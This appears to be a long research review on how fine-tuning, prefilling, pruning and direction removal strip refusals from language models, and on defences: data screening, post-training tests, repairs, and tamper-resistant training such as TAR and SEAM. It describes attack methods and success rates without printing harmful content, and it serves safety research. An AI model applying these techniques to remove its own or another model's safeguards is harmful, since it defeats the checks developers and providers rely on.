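Prefilling does not change a model's weights, yet it produces answers that the model would otherwise refuse to give, so the model must already have the knowledge to write them. The main explanations of why small attacks work all start from this premise, so an attacker only has to change whether the model answers or refuses.

Researchers disagree about what determines whether a model refuses or complies with a request. It may depend on the opening words of the answer, on a small part of the network, or on weights that ordinary training also changes by accident.

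### How a small shift reverses the choice

Suppose a model's first token after a harmful request begins either a refusal or an answer, with a 99% chance of a refusal. The odds of refusing are then 99 to 1, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is about 4.6. The log-odds also equal the model's score for the refusal token minus its score for the answer token. Fine-tuning on harmful answers lowers the refusal score and raises the answer score, so if each moves by 2.5, the log-odds fall by 5.

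| Fall in log-odds | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 6 | 20% |

In this invented example, the first two units of the fall barely lower the refusal rate, but the next three bring it below half. A model can therefore seem almost unharmed shortly before it stops refusing most of the requests it used to refuse.

Teaching the model an unfamiliar procedure with 50 details that it considered unlikely would take about 50 such shifts instead of one.

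### The opening words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a follow-up to Qi's fine-tuning attacks of 2023, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. To test this, they compared chat models with the base models they came from. They gave both models the same harmful request and the same beginning of a harmful answer, then measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

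D = Σᵥ p_chat(v) × log [p_chat(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and D is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities. If the chat model gives 99% to refusing and 1% to answering, while the base model gives 20% and 80%, D is about 1.5. If the chat model later gives two words 55% and 45%, while the base model gives each 50%, D is only 0.005.

Across 330 harmful answers, the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B diverged from their base models far more at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models would have.

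Base models also usually refused when the first few words of a refusal were written for them. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had evidently learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training could work by teaching them little more than the opening words.

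If safety training works mainly through the first few tokens of a response, an attack should change those tokens most, and protecting them should stop it. Qi and colleagues confirmed both predictions. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the first tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They repeated the attack with a penalty that mainly restricted changes to the first five tokens, and the final success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Someone attacking a downloaded model would leave out the penalty, but the experiment is good evidence that the opening tokens matter.

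Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, suggest a reason why safety training mainly affects the opening of a response. After "I cannot", a base model can largely predict the rest of a refusal, so training on those later tokens changes the model very little.

The proof assumes that the probability of each later token approaches 1. In measurements on two Llama base models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off closer to 0.5. The paper points out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, which offers many ways to say the same thing. But a token with probability 0.5 still gets half the maximum push from training, so the argument explains why early tokens change more than later ones, but not why later ones would hardly change.

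Other forms of safety training have effects that reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that presents the examples in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers.

Deeper safety training doesn't seem to solve the problem, however. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after the first words of a harmful answer. Prefilling attacks, which supply those first words, then succeeded less than 5% of the time, down from between 42% and 57%. But fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove the model's refusals, although less completely in several cases. This suggests that shallow training isn't the only weakness.

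### A small part of the network

A second explanation is that refusal depends on few of a model's weights, so an attacker has little to change. Jain and colleagues compared models' weights before and after safety training, mostly in small models trained on an artificial language, with some checks on Llama. The difference, ΔW, was small and acted mainly on unsafe requests. It also moved the activations for those requests in directions that the original weights hardly used.

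They then adjusted the size of this change by setting the weights to

W = W_before + α ΔW

Raising α from 0 to 1 mainly changed how the model handled unsafe requests, and for one training method, values above 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks. Safety training seems to act here like a small addition to the network. Cancelling it would remove little else from the model, which fits the small utility losses in many attacks.

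Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama-2 chat models for the weights responsible for refusals. They estimated how much each weight mattered, for refusals and for ordinary instructions separately, by multiplying it by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. They then selected the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Setting fewer than 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights to zero, chosen this way, brought the attack success rate close to 100%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

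A related experiment removed selected directions from the weight matrices instead of single weights. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in a matrix, or about 2.5%, was enough to disable most refusals.

Removing the weights that mattered most for refusals, including those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, reduced accuracy to about 35%. So refusal also relies on weights that the model needs for other tasks, and the 3% are only the refusal weights that the researchers could separate from those.

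Freezing those weights only partly protects a model from fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 harmless Alpaca examples with nothing frozen, the attack success rate rose to 94%. When they froze the 67% of weights most important for safety, it still reached 89%. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, reducing the rate from 53% to 23%. These rates may be too high, because any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. The location of that mechanism therefore explains attacks that delete or edit it better than it explains fine-tuning.

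In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for weights that help a model write harmful answers. They set between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights to zero, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. The models then gave far fewer usable harmful answers, even when the researchers used prefilling or disabled refusals. The models kept most of their ordinary abilities, though instruction-following declined the most.

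Weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also affected other types, such as hate speech. A shared component could explain why training on a few examples from some categories changes a model's behaviour in the rest. The separation between harmful answers and ordinary abilities was clearest in models with safety training, so that training may have created the separation.

Models without these weights could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored their ability to give harmful answers, further evidence that the knowledge had survived.

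Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that safety has its own place in a network. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights. Changes along these directions strengthened the effects of fine-tuning on both harmful examples and maths problems. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. Removing the part of the resulting weight change that lay along these directions reduced harmfulness and maths ability together.

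These results conflict less than they seem to. Wei and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues excluded weights that matter for ordinary tasks, while Ponkshe and colleagues took the largest directions of change regardless of what else those directions affected. A few weights can be specific to safety even if most of the weights involved in safety also serve ordinary tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless requests produce activations in overlapping regions, but the two sets of activations could vary in mostly the same directions and still differ consistently along one other direction.

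### Overlap with harmless training

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, which is harder to explain because the data contains no answers to harmful requests. If refusals depended on 1,000 directions in the space of 8 billion weights, a random update would have only about one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Harmless fine-tuning should therefore leave refusals almost untouched if it changes the weights at random.

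The studies that selected especially damaging harmless examples suggest that some updates overlap with the safety mechanism from the start. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that even updates without this overlap can drift into it. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

where g is the gradient of the harmless task and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first term may be at right angles to the safety directions, but the second need not be. In that case the movement along the safety directions grows with t². The damage grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴, so doubling the training time would increase it sixteenfold.

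Springer and colleagues tested part of this theory by fine-tuning two small models on seven datasets and measuring how far each weight change extended along safety-sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap mostly distinguished damaging datasets from safer ones, but it didn't clearly flag the 100 Alpaca examples selected with He and colleagues' gradient method. With LoRA, the overlap showed no clear relationship with harm.

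The experiments did not test the fourth-power law, and the slow start it predicts did not appear in the study of 138 fine-tuned models. In that study, about two-fifths of the typical rise in compliance came in the first eighth of training, whereas under fourth-power growth only 1/4,096 of the total damage would occur by then. These results don't strictly contradict the law, because it applies only to the beginning of training and concerns probabilities rather than compliance rates.

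In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive limits on what a developer can preserve during fine-tuning. If the developer mixes in safety examples, the trade-off between safety and capability is worse when the safety data and the new task contain similar requests but call for different answers. If the developer keeps the weights within a distance ε of the original, the safety loss rises by at most L × ε, where L measures how steeply that loss can change nearby. Small weight changes are therefore guaranteed to do little damage if L is small, but could do heavy damage if L is large.

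The first result is consistent with attacks that use harmful examples, which pair the kinds of request found in safety training with the opposite answers. It doesn't readily explain why training on harmless lists would weaken refusals. The experiments also provide little evidence about refusals, because Chen and colleagues used a general instruction dataset in place of safety data.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether overlap is necessary. (They are not the group behind the 1,000-example study.) They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples and on the 100 that conflicted least with safety, as ranked by the methods of He and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues. They also tested versions of the model with additional safety training. The table shows attack success rates.

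| Model | Before | Random examples | Least conflict, He method | Least conflict, Guan method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 more safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 more | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflict usually reduced the damage, but more than half of the test requests still got harmful answers. Strong conflict in the training examples is therefore not necessary for this damage, at least as these methods measure conflict.

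These runs were unusually destructive. Earlier studies found that 100 random Alpaca examples did much less harm to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and here LoRA training on 100 examples left the original Llama-3.1-8B with an attack success rate of only 2.4%. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also cut that model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. Part of the loss of refusals may therefore come from general damage caused by harsh training, although Qwen2.5-7B lost under 5 points on MMLU while its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

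The table is also relevant to another explanation, from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which argues that models are "elastic" and tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises it, there is far more pretraining data than safety data, so pretraining has a much stronger influence on the model. The theory also predicts, surprisingly, that models with deeper safety training should revert faster.

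Guo and colleagues' results give this prediction mixed support. After fine-tuning on random examples, the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than the original, but the one with about 10,000 ended up safer. This is only a rough test, because it compares how safe the models were after training, not how quickly they changed.

### Stock phrases or a shared sense of harm

Researchers disagree most sharply about what a model learns from being trained to refuse. It may memorise a few stock opening phrases and attach them to certain requests, as the 1,000-example study proposes, or it may use a general representation of harm that covers fraud, malware and hate speech.

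Both ideas predict that an attack will spread to categories outside its training data, one because refusals in every category begin with the same words, and the other because the categories share a mechanism. The cross-category results of Yang and colleagues therefore can't distinguish between them.

Evidence from inside the models is more useful. Memorised openings don't explain why weights identified from malware examples affect hate speech even when the model can't refuse. They also don't explain why harmful and harmless cases become easier to separate further into an answer, long after any stock opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found this by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at different points in an answer and examining the model's activations there. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found also suggests a shared signal, as does the drop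 in harmfulness ratings after training on one prompt.

The two ideas are compatible if a model's recognition of harm is broad and durable but only weakly linked to the first words of its answer. Fine-tuning could then break the link and leave the recognition intact. Guo and colleagues found signs of this when they converted the activations at each layer of a fine-tuned Llama model into token scores. The score for refusing still rose through the later layers, but the score for complying rose earlier and ended higher.

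They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing, and they conclude that the final layer is mainly responsible for the change. That doesn't follow, because a model calculates its next-token scores directly from its final-layer activations. Copying them would transfer nearly all of the safe model's preference whichever layers fine-tuning had changed.

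Their repair experiments are more convincing. Training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the answers with a refusal phrase, without any retraining, reduced the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. These results suggest that fine-tuning had not erased the models' ability to recognise harm.

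### What the explanations leave open

An explanation based on opening words doesn't fully fit reasoning models. In GPT-OSS-20B, whether the model refuses tends to be settled gradually as it reasons, yet training on a single prompt removed most of its refusals. The vulnerability in such a model must involve more than the first few tokens.

None of the explanations accounts for how much the order of the examples or the random seed can matter, or for the conflicting results of training Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems.

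The theories also can't predict how many examples an attack will need. They give reasons to expect a small number, but finding out whether a new model will stop refusing harmful requests after ten examples or a hundred still requires fine-tuning it.

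## Whether screening training data can stop these attacks

Screening can stop a few dozen training examples from removing a model's refusals only if someone sees the data before training and can decline to run the training. With an open-weight model, usually nobody is in that position.

### Who could screen the data

The provider of a hosted fine-tuning service is best placed to screen training data. *Surgery* (2026) points out that the provider also runs the fine-tuned model on its own machines and is therefore responsible for keeping it safe. Most defences in this field are designed for such services. *Antibody* (2026), for example, assumes that the provider fully controls the fine-tuning process.

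A platform that hosts datasets could remove openly harmful collections, but it sees only what people publish, not what they train on, and an attacker can write or generate 100 examples privately. It could also hardly ban Alpaca or Dolly, the harmless instruction sets that weakened refusals in many experiments. Removing harmful collections would also hinder defenders. The defence in *Surgery* requires harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which the paper expects providers to get from public sources.

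Nobody screens the training data when an attacker trains a downloaded model on private hardware. Only attackers who use hosted services need to use harmless data to get past screening.

OpenAI is closing its hosted fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and no customer will be able to start a training job after January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

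### What a filter can and cannot see

A typical filter estimates how likely a single request and its answer are to be harmful, and flags the example if the estimate is above a threshold. This works well for a request for malware paired with working code. But the filter doesn't account for the model being trained or the rest of the dataset, and the damage depends on both. For example, the same harmless answer may change one model much more than another.

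In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well a content filter predicts this damage. They had Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by how likely each was to be unsafe. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from either end of each ranking. The table shows attack success rates on one set of harmful requests, where the original model's rate was 12.8%.

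| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ranked most unsafe | 43.8% | 82.5% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 ranked safest | 18.8% | 66.8% |

The filter's ranking was somewhat useful on Alpaca. On Dolly, the examples it ranked safest did far more damage than random ones, so a low score did not mean an example was safe to train on.

False alarms are a separate problem. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples, a company that uploads 1,000 of them to build a recipe assistant can expect about 10 flags. Someone who uploads 1,000 equally harmless examples to try to weaken the model's refusals can also expect about 10, because flags depend on the text and not the customer's intention. If the provider rejects every dataset with a flag, a harmless set of 1,000 has only a 0.004% chance of passing (0.99 to the power of 1,000). If the provider just deletes the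 flagged examples, both customers lose about 10 and the training goes ahead.

By contrast, if 100 of the 1,000 examples in an upload are plainly harmful and the filter catches 95% of those, it will flag about 104 in total, including about 9 harmless ones. In practice, false alarms would be less evenly spread than in this example, since ordinary records from a hospital or security firm resemble dangerous content more than recipes do.

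Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that any defence judging examples one at a time has basic limits on what it can prevent.

### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

Zhang and colleagues propose a filter that takes the model into account. They begin with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The difference between the model's average activations for the two kinds of answer gives a "compliance direction", v. Each training example then gets the score

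score = (h_data − h_model) · v

where h_data is the average activation over the answer in the dataset and h_model is the activation for the model's own answer. (To save computing time, they estimate h_model from the end of the request.) A high score means that the dataset's answer is further along the compliance direction than the model's own answer would be, so training on it should make the model more compliant.

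The researchers took 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the 20% with the highest scores and fine-tuned on the rest. This reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate from 80.5% to 47.0% with Dolly and from 61.8% to 32.5% with Alpaca. The smaller dataset can't explain much of the drop, because a competing method that also removed 20% of Dolly left the rate at 78.8%. But the original model's rate was 11.0%, so filtering prevented slightly less than half of the increase caused by Dolly. Some of the paper's results for the other two models are identical to the last digit, probably because of a copying error, so the Llama-3.1 figures are the safest to use.

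This kind of filtering also removes 2,000 examples from an honest customer's training data. The riskiest examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, which someone building a general assistant might particularly want to keep.

### Testing the model after training

A provider can also test the model after fine-tuning, without identifying which examples did the damage. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts. If a model fails too many tests in a category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. Such tests can detect weakened refusals even when all the training data was harmless.

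Whether a fine-tuned model passes a safety test depends on the pass mark and on chance. Fraser and colleagues saw a model's harmfulness score shift by 0.09 when they changed only the random seed, so the same training job might pass with one seed and fail with another. They also found that their Llama models scored higher on average when they sampled answers with more randomness, although their Mistral models did not. A provider therefore needs to test the model repeatedly, under the conditions in which customers will use it.

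The tests also have to cover more than the customer's own subject. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about code and one about general subjects. The general set weakened refusals of malicious coding requests the most, with attack success rates of 92% to 98% on three tests.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on a harmless dataset of database queries, and its attack success rate rose from 0% to 12.4%. Whatever checks OpenAI ran at the time did not stop the researchers from using the weakened model.

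*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) combines screening the data with testing the model. An AI agent examines the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and uses what it finds in the data to decide how to question the model. It caught 50% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a provider ran 10,000 training jobs and 10 of them were attacks, the agent would catch about 5 attacks and flag about 100 jobs from honest customers. People would have to review roughly 20 false alarms for every attack caught. The paper concludes that attackers could still get past the agent frequently and that it needs to become cheaper to run.

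### Protecting refusals during training

A provider can also change the training, either by mixing in examples of refusals or by limiting how much the customer's data can change the model. The one-shot study compared several such methods with repairs made after training. In that study, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless database queries raised its attack success rate from 0% to 15.4%.

| Method | When | Attack success rate | Score on database task | Extra GPU hours |
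|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Alternating with safety data | During | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| Safety examples with a hidden trigger | During | 6.9% | 91.5 | 0.21 |
| Limiting changes to the first tokens | During | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| Adjusting the training token by token | During | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| Deleting weights linked to harm | After | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
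| Resetting some weights to their old values | After | 2.1% | 96.8 | 1.33 |
| Training on one refusal | After | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

The two methods that added safety data during training lowered the customer's task score by 5 to 8 points and still left some of the damage. Limiting changes to the first tokens worked better and lowered the score less. The last row shows the researchers' own method, and researchers usually have more practice getting good results from their own method than from a competitor's.

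Tian and colleagues tested a harder case, in which all 300 of the customer's examples are harmful. Their defence, SafeHold, adds two terms to the loss that the training minimises:

L = L_customer + λ₁ L_first + λ₂ L_refusal

L_customer is the ordinary loss on the uploaded data. The other two terms use eight harmful requests that the provider chose beforehand. L_first grows as the model's probabilities for the first token of an answer move away from the original model's, and L_refusal grows as a complete, standard refusal becomes less probable. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. Every update therefore balances the customer's examples against the provider's, and the provider doesn't need to know which of the customer's examples are harmful.

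Across five models and three tests of malicious coding requests, SafeHold reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 23%. Five competing defences left it between 47% and 94%. The models answered 52% of these requests before the attack, so SafeHold made them stricter than they were originally.

The experiment is also relevant to the theory that refusals depend mainly on an answer's opening words. When the researchers protected only the first token, the success rate was 62%. In a separate test, they examined 32 requests for which a model fine-tuned with harmful code assigned at least a 90% probability to opening with a refusal. The model still produced harmful content for 22 of them.

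SafeHold depended on careful tuning. For one model, halving λ₂ raised the average attack success rate from 35% to 70%, and doubling it raised the rate to 59%. The results on ordinary tasks are harder to interpret. The undefended models refused 59% of safe requests in a test of excessive caution, which is strange for models that had just learned to comply with nearly everything. With SafeHold, that figure was under 3%, and coding scores rose above those of the original models. Since the main experiments used only harmful uploads, they show little about how well an honest customer's model would learn its task.

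### Repairing the model afterwards

Repairing a model can take as little data as attacking it. In the one-shot study, the researchers fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each on a single example of refusing a general request to get around security checks. Attack success fell from 95.5% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral-7B and from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. All three final rates were lower than before the harmful fine-tuning. The repair also worked on models fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples.

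The phrase "a single refusal" understates the work involved, as the example counts for attacks do. The researchers used an optimisation procedure to choose the example from 256 candidates, and the choice mattered. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, three general refusals each brought the attack success rate to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. Using more examples barely improved safety and made the models worse at the customer's task. The paper's main measures also don't include how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests, a likely side effect of training on only a refusal.

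The researchers explain the result by the similarity of the gradients. The update from one general refusal changed the weights in much the same directions as the average update from all 256 examples, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a few examples can restore refusals for much the same reason that a few can remove them.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that a provider repairing a model may not know which examples caused the damage, how they changed the model or whether a customer will fine-tune it again. The one-shot results suggest that knowing the examples and their effects matters less than it seems to, since the same refusal worked as a repair after very different kinds of training. Further fine-tuning remains a problem because each new round may require another repair.

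Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, developed a repair for organisations that download models other people have fine-tuned. It needs no training. They compute a safety direction v, of length 1, from the original model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, much as one would to remove refusals. They then change certain weight matrices W in the fine-tuned model to

W′ = W + λ v (vᵀW)

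This change enlarges the part of each layer's output that lies along the refusal direction v, which direction removal subtracts. With λ = 0.2, a component of 5 along v becomes 6. Han and Takahashi compute the direction once for each original model, which takes a minute or two for small models, and apply it to all versions derived from that model.

They tested the adapter on 20 publicly available versions of four models. The table shows average scores before and after, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is better. A model scores higher on "Harmless requests" when it refuses fewer of them.

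| Original model | Versions | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

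Safety improved in every group, but the models also refused harmless requests more often. For the largest model, the average of the four scores fell slightly, from 50.8 to 50.5. The average also fell for three of the Llama-3.2-1B versions. For one of them, using ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless requests when computing v turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5.

The smaller differences are uncertain because all three judge models agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. For the two smallest groups, using one judge instead of the majority could turn the safety gain into a loss.

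### Which defences depend on the provider

Whoever runs the training decides whether to screen the data, change the training or test the model before release. On a hosted service that is the provider, and customers can't skip these steps. Users who download a model run the training themselves, so these steps are optional. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for customer service has good reason to filter its data, add safety examples and test the result, but an attacker has no reason to.

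A company can repair a model it found online without having controlled the original training, but repairs depend on someone wanting the model to be safe. The safety adapter is a separate file that a user can leave off, and Han and Takahashi do not claim that it withstands an attacker who has the weights. A model repaired with one refusal is presumably still vulnerable to the attack that made the repair necessary.

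### What screening still achieves

On hosted services, screening keeps attackers from using openly harmful examples, the simplest and most reliable data for an attack. It also catches customers who upload such examples carelessly, and the record of flagged uploads can help a provider decide which accounts to investigate. A dataset's size alone wouldn't identify an attack, since OpenAI accepts datasets of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Screening works best alongside tests of the finished model, because the two can detect different problems.

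Screening can reduce accidental damage to an open-weight model when the people fine-tuning it choose to use it. It doesn't increase the amount of data an attacker needs, because the attacker never has to submit that data to anyone. Any safeguard against deliberate tampering has to be in the weights before the developer publishes them.

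## Training models to resist tampering

Some sets of weights may be harder to retrain than others, and the developer chooses which set to publish. The goal of tamper-resistant training is a model that still refuses harmful requests after an attacker retrains it, or that becomes useless in the process.

*A Few Steps Further* sorts fifteen defences by two aims. "Anchoring" defences are meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from taking effect. "Self-destruction" defences let it take effect but are meant to make the model lose its general abilities in the process. TAR is an anchoring defence, and SEAM relies mainly on self-destruction.

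### TAR: simulating the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. They start with a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusals. The training program repeatedly attacks a copy of the model by fine-tuning it for 64 steps, where a step is one update to the weights. It then measures how the attacked copy behaves and adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack would do less damage. The program minimises

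λ₁ × average of L_resist(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. For a model that refuses, L_resist is low when the attacked copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers. L_retain is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to those of the original model. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. Ordinary safety training improves only the behaviour of θ and doesn't control how the model behaves after θ changes.

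Computing the exact gradient of the first part would require tracing how a tiny change in θ affects all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the gradient of L_resist at the attacked weights and uses it to update the original weights.

How long the resistance lasts depends heavily on the choice of L_resist. An earlier approach maximized the attacker's loss, but the resulting models resisted only the first few steps of an attack before that loss fell again. When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to hide dangerous knowledge, they trained the attacked copies to spread their predictions evenly over the possible tokens, and the resistance lasted throughout the simulated attack.

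In one study, training models to resist tampering worked best when the goal was to suppress dangerous knowledge. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, a protected Llama-3-8B averaged 35.2% accuracy on questions related to biological weapons, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model and 25% for guessing. But a few of the attacks restored accuracy to 60% or more, and the defence lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

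Protecting refusals worked much less well. Five fine-tuning attacks had an average success rate of 63.9% against the protected model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary chat model. The protected model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe SEAM's central term as the similarity between two gradients:

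L_backfire = cos(g_harm, g_ordinary)

SEAM pushes the cosine similarity between two gradients, one of the loss on harmful answers and one of the loss on ordinary answers, towards −1, where they point in opposite directions. Other terms in its training loss make harmful answers less probable and refusals more probable.

A small training step of size η on harmful answers changes the loss on ordinary answers by about −η g_harm · g_ordinary, where g_harm and g_ordinary are the gradients of the two losses. If both gradients have length 2 and their cosine is −0.5, their dot product is −2. A step of size 0.01 then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.04 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.02, so the attacker gets a model that is more compliant but worse at ordinary answers.

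This calculation holds only near the published weights, because both gradients change during training. An attacker might also train on harmful and ordinary examples together. Unless the two gradients are exactly opposite, some change to the weights lowers both losses.

Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful. The attack success rate was 76.6% with no added defence, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. The comparison doesn't include utility after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether SEAM achieved its main purpose, which is to ruin the attacked model's abilities.

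### TamperBench's common test

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks, benchmarks and utility measures used to test it. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test models under the same procedure. They applied it to 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The set included base models and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, one of them TAR.

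Each model faced nine attacks. Four used ordinary fine-tuning, with either harmful or harmless data and with either LoRA or full updates. A fifth used harmful examples in French. Three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds jailbreak wording to the harmful training examples. The ninth optimised the internal numbers that represent the input, without changing the weights.

The fine-tuning attacks used 1,350 examples each. The researchers tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model, subject to the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy. They tried only one configuration of the attack on input representations because each run took seven or eight times as much computation as fine-tuning. That attack's comparatively mild effect on the larger models may therefore understate the risk.

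At least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on every model. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. But plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 with full updates and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker would lose little by using the simplest method. Training in French averaged 0.76.

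After the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and refused 12% of requests, while the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84 and refused 10%. Small models' lower scores don't reflect stronger refusals, but answers that were less specific and less convincing. Scores for base models should also be interpreted with some care, because before the attack the Llama ones mostly just continued the text of a request.

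The harmless fine-tuning used passages from books, making it one of the few sources of evidence on how plain text affects refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two harmless attacks, compared with 0.85 after the malicious ones. The 0.35 probably overstates the damage fine-tuning typically does by accident, because it comes from the most harmful of 40 configurations, which someone adapting a model for ordinary work wouldn't search for.

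After training on 64 harmful examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.86 for harmfulness and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93. Their 8-billion-parameter counterparts scored lower under harmful LoRA training, at 0.81 and 0.83 respectively. With jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen3 models scored almost the same, at 0.88 for the 32-billion-parameter version and 0.89 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

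### Defences under the same test

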